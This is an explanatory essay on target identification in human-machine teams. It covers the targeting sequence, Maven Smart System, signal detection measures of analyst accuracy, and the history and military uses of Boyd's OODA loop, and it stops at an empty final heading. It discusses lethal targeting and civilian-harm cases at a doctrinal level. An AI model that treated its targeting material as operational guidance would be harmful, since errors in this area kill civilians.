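# Human-machine teaming for target identification and the OODA loop: what the model explains and what it does not

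## What is target identification, and what does the machine contribute?

Target identification means deciding what a detected object is and whether it is hostile, friendly, neutral or civilian. A radar operator on a warship does it when a blip might be an airliner, and an intelligence analyst does it when working out what a row of lorries in a satellite photograph is. Since 2017 the United States armed forces have given part of this work to software that picks objects out of video, labels them and helps staff choose how to attack them. Such software is a decision aid as long as a person shares in the judgement. People and programs that share the task and depend on each other's output form a human-machine team.

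Officers often describe human-machine teams with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, the American fighter pilot John Boyd's account of action in conflict. In this loop, people observe a situation, interpret it, decide what to do and act, which changes what they observe next. Judging whether the loop explains a correct or mistaken identification requires knowing what identifying a target involves.

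### Detection, classification, identification

Detection is noticing that something is there, such as a moving dot on a road at night. Classification is working out what kind of thing the dot is, first a vehicle and then a pickup truck. Identification is establishing whose truck it is and what its driver is doing, and whether anyone may attack it depends on this step. A sharper image often helps classify a vehicle as a pickup truck, but it helps very little with identification because militias and farmers drive the same pickups.

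The military divides identification a little differently. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, recognises three levels of "combat identification". Staff first establish whether an object is friend, foe or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, when possible, what it intends, for instance from its path relative to friendly forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), define combat identification as a description of a detected object accurate enough "to support an engagement decision".

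Detecting a vehicle does not identify the people in it, as a case from Syria shows. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that detection software picked out a nearby vehicle that American observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. By the survivor's account, the three men inside were farm labourers driving home from an olive press; two died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

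Doctrine calls a properly grounded answer *positive identification*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as an identification that comes from observing and analysing a target's characteristics. The means they list are visual recognition; electronic support systems, which pick up an object's radar and radio emissions; identification friend-or-foe equipment, which sends a coded query and waits for the right reply; "non-cooperative" recognition techniques, which use features that the object shows whether or not its crew answers; and other "physics-based" techniques.

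This definition lists kinds of evidence but does not set a required level of certainty. That level depends on the commander's targeting guidance, which includes identification criteria, and on the rules of engagement, the directives that specify when US forces may fight. The listed means also rely heavily on physical features, so they suit an aircraft or a tank much better than a building that has new occupants but looks the same.

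### Where identification falls in the targeting sequence

US forces pursue a target through six steps, colloquially called the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on Earth. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000).

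| Step | What people do | What happens to the identification |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect a possible target and nominate it for a closer look | Staff know only that something of interest may be there |
| Fix | Focus sensors on the object, locate it precisely, estimate how long it will stay vulnerable | Staff establish positive identification |
| Track | Watch the object continuously | Staff refine the identification; if they lose the object, they return to "fix" and perhaps to "find" |
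| Target | Check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list; estimate civilian harm; pick a weapon; obtain approval | Staff test whether they may attack the object they have identified |
| Engage | Pass the order and attack | Staff confirm once more that the object is hostile |
| Assess | Look for impact and damage | Staff measure the effect of the attack |

Positive identification is formally a product of the "fix" step, but all the later steps depend on it and two of them revisit it. The initial assessment in the last step covers whether the weapon struck and what damage it did, so a missile that hit a wrongly identified building would pass.

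The steps need not happen in order, and staff may run several at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the whole sequence alone, after a much shorter coordination and approval process. This speed weakens identification, because fewer people look at the object before the weapon is released.

The targeting sequence describes the steps taken against a target, whereas the OODA loop describes how the people taking them observe, orient, decide and act. Practitioners do not all prefer the same description. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed twelve employees of the contractor Sonalysts who had experience of command and control (the direction of forces by a commander and staff). Seven thought the loop a good metaphor for joint operations across land, sea, air, space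 and cyberspace. Two did not, and one of them proposed replacing it with the joint targeting cycle, the six-phase planning process that contains the find-to-assess sequence. The sample is small and comes from one company, so it shows only that opinions differ.

### What decision aids do

The current American example is Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the data company Palantir that puts many feeds and tools on one screen. It is one of the products of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and which began with software that sorted drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a detailed public account of the system.

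The software's first use is to cue people, or point them to a place worth looking at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite-imaging firm, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's pictures. Computer-vision models scan such material and flag objects in it.

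They also label what they flag. On a Maven screen, a yellow box marks a potential target in live drone or satellite video, and a human analyst reviews and validates the label. This is detection and classification, in the terms above. A label such as "truck" does not indicate the vehicle's allegiance.

Fusing sources can help more with that question, since a radio intercept may reveal what a picture cannot. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of the system in 2024. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief said the platform has since absorbed "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

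Finally, the system ranks the options for striking a target. In public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and the software compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. This ranking assumes the identification is correct. The system can also suggest targets, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Arms Control Association reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations. Language models were added later to summarise documents and search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

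Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, and that another credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the output of one that used more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

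These are measures of volume and labour. CSIS adds that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but its figures concern speed and staffing. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. More disclosure would help to settle whether it did. The Pentagon office that oversees the system took a new name in November 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the office to share more with the public, as it did under its old name.

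### A live object and a listed site

Marking a moving truck with a yellow box is part of what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets of opportunity. Deliberate targeting starts from a list of known sites. Analysts compile an electronic folder on each site, and a board validates it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Intelligence agencies may also vet a site, but the Joint Chiefs reserve vetting for sites with a high risk of mischaracterisation, because vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. A separate no-strike list holds protected places, such as hospitals and schools.

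By the time forces attack a planned target, the six steps serve mainly to confirm earlier decisions. The analyst had to identify the truck, but for the listed site the task is to check whether the recorded description is still correct. Even a sharp, recent image may show only that a building is there. To learn that its use has changed, someone has to compare new images with old ones or consult civilian records.

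Albergotti reports that American military AI is mostly used to search for unknown or moving targets. For static sites, human reviewers check the target list in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they can send anomalies to software that compares satellite images over time. If they notice no anomaly, they have little reason to use that software. Software that detects trucks very well therefore doesn't protect against an outdated entry on the list. The 2026 strike on a school at Minab in Iran drew attention to this danger. According to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

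### Measuring an identification

The share of targets found is a poor measure of whether a decision aid improves identification. Psychologists use signal detection theory, which measures separately how well an observer distinguishes targets from non-targets and how readily the observer says "target". *Beyond detection rate*, an article on sustained attention, sets out the four possible outcomes. Saying "target" is a hit if the object is a target and a false alarm if it is not. Saying "not a target" is a miss if the object is a target and a correct rejection if it is not.

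The theory treats the evidence as a single quantity, say how much a vehicle looks like a missile launcher. Launchers score higher on average than lorries, but the two spreads overlap. The observer sets a cut-off, the *criterion*, and says "target" whenever the evidence exceeds it. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

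The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer calls targets, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the observer calls targets. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. In its simple form the theory assumes that both spreads are normal and equally wide. A companion formula, which *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery, applies, locates the criterion:

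c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means caution about saying "target", and a negative c means readiness to say it.

Suppose an analyst judges 100 launchers and 100 civilian lorries. Alone, she calls 84 of the launchers and 16 of the lorries targets. Her d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 1.99, and her c is 0. With a decision aid, she calls 93 launchers and 31 lorries targets. Her hit rate has risen by nine points, but her d′ is almost unchanged at 1.48 − (−0.50), or about 1.97, and her c has fallen to −0.49. She is no better at telling launchers from lorries and only says "target" more readily. If her hits had risen to 93 while her false alarms stayed at 16, her d′ would have risen to 2.47, and she would have been better at telling them apart.

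Real targets are usually rarer than this, so the shift produces more false alarms for each extra target found. Among 1,000 vehicles of which 20 are launchers, the analyst's first pair of rates would yield about 17 hits and 157 false alarms, and her second pair about 19 hits and 304 false alarms. She would find about two more launchers but mislabel about 147 more lorries.

An experimenter can do this calculation because she knows which vehicles were launchers. In war, there is usually no evidence that a rejection was correct, and forces may discover a miss only when the launcher fires. A total such as "13,000 targets struck" combines correct identifications with any mistaken ones and omits everything that forces did not strike, so nobody can calculate d′ from it.

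### Why the two errors differ in cost

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can adjust the criterion according to how good or bad each outcome would be. In targeting, the harms from different errors are unequal. A false alarm that leads to an attack kills civilians or friendly troops, which cannot be undone. A miss can sometimes be corrected if the object stays in view, but sometimes there is no second chance, as when a ship's crew mistake an incoming missile for an airliner and may lose the ship.

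The U.S. Air Force tells commanders to weigh the risk to non-combatants and to their own side against the risk of not attacking in time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the balance varies with the war, and a commander may accept more danger to civilians when striking an enemy's weapons of mass destruction in a major campaign than in a limited operation. To that extent, the criterion is a policy that commanders set before any operator looks at a screen.

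The consequences of an error also depend on the step. At "find", a false alarm wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but at "engage" it can kill a family. Cueing software can reasonably flag generously if someone then establishes identity from other evidence. The same setting becomes dangerous when people at later steps treat the flag itself as evidence of who is in the vehicle.

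## Where did the OODA loop come from, and what did Boyd mean by it?

John Boyd (1927–1997) flew fighters in Korea, taught air combat at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School in Nevada and helped design the F-15 and F-16. After retiring as a colonel in 1975, he spent two decades asking why some pilots and armies beat opponents whose equipment is as good as theirs or better. He developed the OODA loop as part of his answer to that question, not to explain how people identify targets.

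Boyd's meaning is hard to establish because he published almost nothing. He worked mainly in briefing slides, which he talked through for hours and kept revising. The standard collection of his slides, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), reproduces a set from August 1987, and its editor, Grant Hammond, has seen 19 different versions.

### The papers of 1976

"Destruction and Creation", a short essay Boyd finished in September 1976, is about how people form concepts and why those concepts stop fitting the world, and it does not mention a loop.

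Boyd describes two mental operations. In "destructive deduction", a person breaks existing concepts into parts and separates those parts from their original wholes. In "creative induction", the person finds qualities that some of the parts share and joins those parts into a new concept. Boyd later illustrated this with a snowmobile, which combines skis, an outboard motor, bicycle handlebars and the treads of a toy tank. The person must be able to trace the new concept back to its parts without contradiction, and the concept must match what people observe. If it fails either test, the person keeps whatever holds together and tries again.

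Success brings its own trouble, in Boyd's view. People who have a working concept stop looking for alternatives and only fine-tune it, while their observations grow more precise until some no longer fit. He supported this with three results from mathematics and physics. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Werner Heisenberg showed that nobody can fix a particle's velocity and position precisely at the same time, which Boyd writes as

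ΔV × ΔQ ≥ h/m

where ΔV and ΔQ are the uncertainties in velocity and position, h is Planck's constant and m is the mass. The third result, the second law of thermodynamics, holds that disorder grows in a closed system. Boyd concluded that refining a concept from the inside makes the mismatch with reality worse, and that only another round of breaking up and rebuilding can reduce it.

These results support Boyd's conclusion only as analogies. Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems, and a soldier's idea of the enemy isn't one. Heisenberg's limit on the product of the uncertainties in position and velocity shrinks as mass increases. For a ten-tonne lorry it is about 7 × 10⁻³⁸ square metres per second, far too small to matter to an observer. But Boyd's practical claim doesn't depend on the physics. Staff who keep refining the coordinates of a listed military compound will not learn that part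 of it has become a school, because that work doesn't require them to check what the compound is.

Boyd also noted that people use observations to shape a concept and then use the concept to shape what they observe next. He included this idea almost twenty years later as one of the paths in his sketch.

The other paper of that year, Boyd's *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* (1976), is a briefing that grew out of a small NASA contract. Boyd wanted a fighter capable of "fast transients", meaning it could gain and lose energy (speed and height) faster than its opponent while out-turning it. *Fast transients?* (2010), on Slightly East of New, the website of Boyd's collaborator Chet Richards, explains that this was unusual because designers had concentrated on gaining energy until about the late 1960s. A pilot who can also lose energy abruptly may force a pursuer to fly past him.

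On the next slide Boyd moved from aircraft to conflict in general. To win, he wrote, "we should operate at a faster tempo than our adversaries" or inside their "time scales". They would then find our actions ambiguous and become confused. Tempo here is the speed and rhythm of action relative to an opponent. In a dogfight, engineers can measure how fast an aircraft changes speed, height and direction. Slightly East of New points out that Boyd didn't specify what the "quickest rate of change" would mean anywhere else.

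### The F-86 and the MiG-15

Boyd's best-known example came from the Korean War. By American figures, the F-86 Sabre destroyed about ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost, and in 1977 Boyd put the ratio at 11 to 1. This puzzled him because the MiG climbed and accelerated better and held a tighter sustained turn. American pilots were generally better trained, but he did not think that fully explained the gap.

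The Australian military historian Stephen Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, describes Boyd's explanation. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view, so he could observe and orient himself sooner. Its hydraulic controls worked "just like power steering in a car", so he could turn a decision into a manoeuvre faster. With each exchange of moves, the MiG pilot fell further behind until he became disoriented.

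Robinson thinks this example did more than anything else to spread the theory. Historians have since lowered the estimated kill ratio. Kenneth Werrell puts it at 8.2 to 1, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson at about 5.8 to 1, and Thomas McKelvey Cleaver at no more than 1.5 to 1. Cleaver argues that the Air Force lowered its standards for success. A damaged Sabre that got back to base did not count as a combat loss, even if it never flew again. By 1952 a pilot could get credit for a "kill" based on gun-camera film, even if nobody had seen the MiG go down.

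Dildy and Thompson also break the figure down by opponent. Sabres destroyed about 1.4 MiGs for each Sabre lost against two elite Soviet fighter divisions, and about nine against everyone else. The Sabre's better canopy and controls should have helped against both groups, so the gap suggests that the pilots' experience mattered more. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the elite divisions left in early 1952 and later Sabre models had more responsive controls.

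Some MiG losses had little to do with decisions made in a dogfight. At very high speeds the MiG could flip and go into a spin. Almost half the losses of two other Soviet divisions between January and August 1952 happened during take-off or landing, when Sabre pilots lay in wait above the airfields. Moscow kept its part in the war secret and did not let its pilots cross the coastline, so many damaged American aircraft escaped out to sea. Boyd reached Korea in late March 1953 and flew 29 missions. Sabres were plentiful then and Soviet pilots had grown cautious, so little that he saw would have made him doubt the official ratio.

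When Roger Spiller, of the US Army's staff college, argued in the early 1980s that the whole theory rested on Korea, Boyd replied that the loop had come from flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototypes that flew against each other in 1974. If he was right, the lower ratio takes away the theory's most persuasive illustration but does not change its origin. Robinson concludes that the loop does not adequately explain the air war in Korea, though he still considers it valuable.

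The example also offers little information about target identification. Boyd's explanation starts once the Sabre pilot has recognised the other aircraft as a MiG. Boyd explains how the canopy helps the pilot see where the MiG is going, but not how he knows which side it belongs to.

### How orientation joined the loop

When Boyd briefed the Korean example in May 1978, he described a three-stage "observation-decision-action loop". The canopy helped with observation, and the controls helped with decision and action. He added orientation later. Hammond recalls that Boyd at first called the opening stage "sensing", but people laughed at the name "SODA loops".

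All four stages are in the final version of *Patterns of Conflict*, the briefing that Boyd developed between 1977 and December 1986. He kept the 1976 slide about faster tempo but reworded the aim as getting inside the adversary's "Observation–Orientation–Decision–Action time cycle or loop". He also applied the idea far beyond aircraft, in a survey of warfare from Sun Tzu to modern guerrillas. According to Slightly East of New (2010), Boyd was the first to conclude that blitzkrieg and guerrilla warfare express a common philosophy. He thought that in both, the attacker avoids the enemy's main strength and targets the connections that hold the enemy together.

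In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (May 1987), Boyd gave orientation its special place. He began by criticizing how the armed forces had responded to fiascos such as the evacuation of Saigon and the failed "Desert I" mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. They had asked for more sensors, computers, displays and "fusion centers", all tied into one giant system, and he thought this treated hardware as the solution. His description of that system would fit today's Maven Smart System fairly well.

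Boyd wanted to start from people. He defined orientation as a person's images or impressions of the world, as shaped by genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. He called it the *Schwerpunkt*, or focal point, because "it shapes the way we interact with the environment", which includes what we notice, what we decide and how we act. The loops we run now also shape our later orientation.

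Boyd therefore argued that commanders should build a shared orientation. People who have faced the same varied situations together come to see things in similar ways, so they can coordinate with few explicit messages. That saves time and gives the enemy less to intercept. He also wanted commanders to keep in direct touch with events. One of his examples is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who visited his units and listened in on their radio networks during the 1967 war. This once allowed him to correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters.

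The Gavish story also points to a danger in Boyd's advice. People who see things alike can make the same mistake, and their agreement will then reassure them. Boyd accepted that an orientation could be "right or wrong". He relied on constant contact with the outside world to guard against error, and warned that a command system that makes its people look inward will fall apart.

The same briefing equates the OODA loop with the "C&C loop", the process of command and control. The idea, which began with a single pilot, now covered a commander and staff.

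### What "getting inside" an opponent's loop meant

Speed was only part of what Boyd meant by the phrase. His slides repeatedly call for quicker action, but in *Patterns of Conflict* he tells his audience to go through the loop "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". People still often explain the phrase as a matter of speed. The historian Martin van Creveld, for example, compared the loser to a chess player who may make only one move for every two by his opponent.

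For Boyd, the purpose of getting inside an opponent's loop was to create a mismatch between the events he expects and those he has to deal with, so that he overreacts to some threats and underreacts to others. A column that attacks every morning at dawn by the same road may move very fast, but the defenders soon know what to expect. By Boyd's standard, the column gets inside their loop if it instead makes a feint one morning, waits a day and arrives by another road. It has acted more slowly, but the defenders are responding to an attack that isn't coming.

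Boyd expected the damage to spread beyond one commander's view of the situation. He wanted to surround the enemy with menace, uncertainty and mistrust so that its units would stop working together. Speed could do similar harm to one's own side. *Organic Design* warns that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to "confusion, disorder, and ultimately to chaos". A force that acts quickly needs people whose efforts fit together and who can act sensibly without waiting for orders. Hammond interprets Boyd's idea of rapidity as including knowing when to slow down.

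Boyd's theory comes closest to target identification in its treatment of deception. For air combat, he recommended combining "quick/clear scanning sensors" with "suppressed/distorted signatures", so that a force can see well while the enemy has trouble seeing what is coming. In signal detection terms, a force that makes its launchers look like lorries lowers the enemy's sensitivity (d′). Boyd said more about disrupting the enemy's identifications in this way than about checking one's own.

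### Boyd's sketch, path by path

Boyd first drew the loop for his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, which has only four slides. Richards, who made the computer graphic, describes how the drawing developed in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Slightly East of New, 2025). He received a pencil draft by post in early 1995, and he and Boyd then argued for months, mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box. Boyd worried especially about the arrows from new information and previous experience into genetic heritage. In the end he linked every element to every other with solid arrows. The sketch is dated 28 June 1995, and Boyd finished revising the briefing by January 1996, a little over a year before he died.

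The stages run from left to right, and the labels below come from the diagram in Air University's *Errata*, which corrects a truncated printing. In this example, an analyst is watching a truck on drone video.

During **observation**, she takes in "outside information", here the video, and "unfolding circumstances", such as fighting a few miles away. She also sees the effects of her own side's earlier actions. A *feed-forward* path carries all this to orientation.

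**Orientation.** Boyd drew five elements:

- *Cultural traditions* include her unit's habits, such as what it regards as suspicious.
- *Genetic heritage* covers what she was born with, including the limits of human eyesight.
- *Previous experiences* are the trucks she has watched before and how those cases turned out.
- *New information* is what has just come in, say that the truck has stopped under some trees.
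- *Analyses and synthesis* are the taking apart and putting together that Boyd had described in "Destruction and Creation".

The elements are all connected, so they influence each other. An analyst's experience affects how she interprets a truck under trees, and that truck may change how she interprets the ones she saw earlier.

**Decision and action.** A second feed-forward path leads from orientation to decision, which Boyd labelled "hypothesis", and a third leads from decision to action, which he labelled "test". The labels suit identification well, because the analyst's judgement that the truck is a launcher is a guess that she can test by asking for a look from another sensor. In targeting, however, the action may also be a missile strike, which Boyd's label "test" covers too. A strike cannot be undone, and it may destroy the evidence of what the truck was.

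One feedback path runs from decision back to observation. If the analyst guesses that the truck is a launcher, she can look for a crew or a support vehicle before she does anything else. Another path runs from action back to observation, so she can see what happened. A third passes through the outside world, which changes in response. For example, the driver may hear the drone and move off.

**Implicit guidance and control.** The last two paths bypass decision. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, from Slightly East of New, describes them as running from orientation "straight to observation and action". The path to observation directs the analyst's eyes to the parts of the picture she has learned from experience to check. The path to action lets a trained person respond without stopping to choose, as when a pilot turns sharply away from an incoming missile.

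Boyd cared a great deal about these last two paths. *The Essence of Winning and Losing* begins with an "implicit repertoire", the practices that people must make intuitive to cope with urgent and unpredictable demands. Nobody has time to train for everything. Slightly East of New treats the sketch as Boyd's answer to how people choose that repertoire and add to it when circumstances change.

The same paths can also carry a mistake. If the analyst already expects a launcher, her orientation will direct her attention to whatever looks like one, perhaps without her noticing. Feedback and new information can change her orientation and so correct the mistake. But Boyd put no numbers on any path, so the sketch does not show how much contrary evidence it would take to change her mind, or whether that evidence would arrive before the order to fire.

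### Which version was Boyd's?

Hammond writes that Boyd "never created" the familiar circle of four arrows and that it grossly oversimplifies his idea. Boyd's own drawing is indeed much richer, but the documents do not support the further claim, made by some of his admirers, that the four-step loop is other people's misunderstanding.

| Date | Document | Form of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| August 1976 | *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* | No loop; "inside our adversaries' time scales" |
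| May 1978 | Early *Patterns of Conflict* briefing | Three stages, without orientation |
| December 1986 | Final *Patterns of Conflict* | Four stages, named in order |
| May 1987 | *Organic Design for Command and Control* | Four stages, with orientation shaping the others |
| 1989 | Boyd's own explanations | Four stages, one after another |
| June 1995 to January 1996 | *The Essence of Winning and Losing* | The sketch, with its many paths |

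*Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, on Richards's site Slightly East of New, is the source for the 1989 entry. The entry is significant because the site is sympathetic to Boyd and prefers the sketch. The article also dates the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" to the mid-1970s at the latest. The idea is that old, but the 1976 wording and the three stages of 1978 suggest that the four-letter name came later. Spiller was using the name by the early 1980s.

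The term "OODA loop" appears on several slides in the 1987 set of briefings, though the diagram does not. Hammond's appendix to the collected briefings adds to the confusion by stating that the OODA loop does not appear in that set. Boyd had used the term but not explained it. Richards counted 319 slides from before the last briefing and found the phrase by itself on only five pages, none of which defines it. Almost everywhere else, it follows the word "inside".

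Boyd taught a loop of successive steps for about a decade, and by 1987 he was also saying that orientation shapes all the other steps. The sketch illustrates this later idea. He might well have changed it again, since he called it a "sketch", his files contain many prototypes, and Richards guesses that more versions would have followed. The simpler loop had long been in circulation by the time he drew the sketch, and Robinson judges that the final version has had little influence by comparison.

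## How do armed forces use the loop?

Armed forces mostly adopted the four-step loop, and they use it for four purposes. Instructors use it to teach officers to think about an opponent, and doctrine writers use it to describe command and control. Planners use it to specify information systems and, more recently, to decide what work AI should do. Each use needs its own assessment, because a model that suits the classroom may be a poor specification for software.

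### Teaching officers to think about an opponent

New Marine lieutenants learn about the loop from *Decision Making*, a U.S. Marine Corps student handout used at the Basic School in Virginia. It is meant to make them aware of how they decide, so that they can turn a decision into action before the enemy does. Its account is fairly close to Boyd's sketch. It describes orientation as the most decisive step and as a lens that guides what a person notices, and it describes the loop as "not a simple, linear process or circular sequence". However, the learning objectives require students to "define the steps of the OODA Cycle without omission", which rewards memorising the list.

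Tremblay (2015), a former instructor at the Marines' Infantry Officer Course, thought the four-stage list was displacing Boyd's fuller model. In *Shaping and Adapting*, a paper for the Marine Corps staff college, he called the four-stage circle in most doctrinal publications "highly misleading". He believed it led trainers to value absolute speed over speed relative to the enemy. He thought instructors taught a simplified version partly because few had had time to work through Boyd's briefings in full.

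The "70% Solution" is the part of the lesson that fits target identification worst. The handout tells officers to act quickly on an imperfect plan rather than wait for a "perfect sight picture", since the enemy is short of information too. This is reasonable advice for choosing a route of attack, but an officer who applies it to identifying who is in a vehicle calls someone a target on weaker evidence. The justification also fails if the driver is a farmer, because he isn't competing with the officer to act first.

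### Describing command and control

Chapter 2 of the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996), which the Corps still lists as current, takes the loop as the "point of departure" for its theory of command. Its endnote cites Boyd's *Patterns of Conflict* and *Organic Design* but not the briefing that contains his sketch of the loop, which he had finished about nine months before the manual came out.

In its manual, the U.S. Marine Corps uses the loop to present command as a continuous process instead of a series of orders passed down. "Command" is the exercise of authority, and "control" is the feedback about its effects, which lets the commander adjust. In a force with many decision makers, many loops run at once and at different speeds. According to the manual, the side that consistently completes its loops faster gains a growing advantage. But only speed relative to the enemy counts, patience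 is sometimes right, and the aim is "not merely rapid action, but also meaningful action". Tremblay's complaint about absolute speed therefore applies more to how Marines came to teach the idea than to the manual itself.

A few pages later, the manual ranks information in four classes. Raw data are unprocessed signals. Processed data are signals in a form people can read, such as a developed photograph. Knowledge is data that someone has evaluated for reliability and relevance, and understanding is knowledge applied to a particular situation. According to the manual, machines can do much of the processing and some of the evaluation, but reaching understanding takes judgement, "a purely human skill" beyond any artificial intelligence of the day. That assessment of AI dates from 1996 and is less useful now than the ranking. A yellow box around a truck on a Maven screen, for example, is only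 processed data under this ranking until somebody evaluates it.

The manual also explains why people may forget to do so. People who watch an event themselves have a sense of how uncertain it is, but they usually lose that sense when they receive the information second-hand. The Marine Corps considers this especially dangerous when "impressively displayed information appears especially reliable". This warning applies to decision aids more directly than the loop does, because the loop's observation stage does not distinguish between what people see and what is reported to them.

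### Specifying information systems

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and headquarters of all the services. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) organises the plan around three functions, "sense", "make sense" and "act". Its aim to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle" is recognisably Boyd's, though the text mentions neither him nor the loop. Breaking Defense reports that an Air Force doctrine note on joint all-domain operations explicitly set out how the concept fits the OODA loop.

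In the strategy, "sense" means collecting data from every source, combining them and sharing them over a common network. "Make sense" means analysing the data, with AI to speed up the work, to understand the situation and predict what the adversary will do. "Act" means making a decision and sending it out, so deciding is no longer a separate stage. Some of the deciding also happens earlier, because the Department of Defense wants "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven" authorities that let commanders respond quickly when a given event occurs.

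The three functions suit people who have to buy equipment. An engineer can test whether a network carries a radar track to a ship within two seconds, but cannot test in the same way whether the ship's officers have understood the track correctly. The strategy requires "make sense" to produce a reliable, real-time understanding that the whole force shares, but the network can only guarantee that everyone receives the same picture. The definition of "make sense" leaves out previous experience and culture, which Boyd included in orientation. The strategy covers training and education separately, in its workforce plans. Boyd objected to much the same division in *Organic Design*.

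In Militär Debatt's *Loopen bakom OODA* (2026), two serving Swedish officers, Erik Bengtsson and Kenny Grip, complain that daily staff work is far from the plan. They say officers spend their time hunting for documents and moving information between systems with different security levels, so people serve as the interface between machines. Bengtsson and Grip see a second loop behind the OODA loop, defined by how fast a force can develop, secure and introduce new software. Suppose a detector keeps labelling a new model of lorry as a missile launcher. However quickly an operator goes through her own loop, the error will recur until someone corrects the software and installs the new version.

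### Giving AI its jobs

In its AI strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) uses the loop to assign tasks to AI. AI is meant to improve "observation fidelity", enrich orientation "through better sense-making and context", support more informed decisions and provide autonomous capabilities.

Armed forces use the loop as a checklist. It makes sure planners consider every stage, but it gives them no basis for deciding whether a machine or a person should handle a particular stage, and it sets no standard for success.

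Planners who use the checklist also have to treat the stages as separate, but in Boyd's sketch orientation steers observation through implicit guidance and control. The people who train a detector do some of the orienting before the software observes anything, because they choose the categories it will report and the examples it learns from. An analyst who sees only the label may not know what they chose.

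### Why the loop is not the targeting sequence

The same Air Force strategy lists "Accelerate the Kill Chain", which means shortening the time from sensor to weapon, as a separate aim from better decision-making. This separation is sound because the loop describes an agent facing an opponent, while the targeting sequence, from "find" to "assess", is an administrative order of work.

| | OODA loop | Targeting sequence |
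|---|---|---|
| Subject | A pilot, a staff or an army in a conflict | One target and the work that staff do on it |
| The other side | Observes, decides and tries to mislead | Something to locate, identify and perhaps attack |
| Interpretation | Goes on throughout | Produces positive identification at "fix", which later steps refine and confirm |
| Authority | Not specified | Legal checks and approval before an attack |
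| End | None, since each action changes what people observe next | Assessment of the attack |

Matching the targeting steps to the OODA loop, with "find" as observation, "fix" as orientation, "target" as decision and "engage" as action, makes orientation a step that staff finish. Once they have recorded a truck as a launcher, they have "oriented", and they must reopen the question if a later sign suggests that it carries olives. In Boyd's account, the analyst is still orienting when that sign appears, and her orientation had already affected which truck she nominated.

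Treating targeting as an OODA loop can also weaken the legal checks. The loop's decision stage does not include a no-strike list or an estimate of civilian harm, and it does not specify who may approve an attack. An officer who thinks of the targeting sequence as his own OODA loop may come to see these checks only as delays that help the enemy. He may be right when the target is a mobile launcher, but a building that has stood in the same place for ten years has no decision cycle for him to outpace.

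More basically, the loop presupposes an opponent, which is what identification has to establish. The Marine Corps applies it to "any two-sided conflict", but until staff have identified a driver, they don't know whether he is on the other side or a civilian. If they start by imagining an opponent with a loop of his own, a stop under some trees looks like concealment. Boyd's emphasis on deception makes this worse, since a clever enemy would also try to look innocent.

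### What twelve practitioners thought

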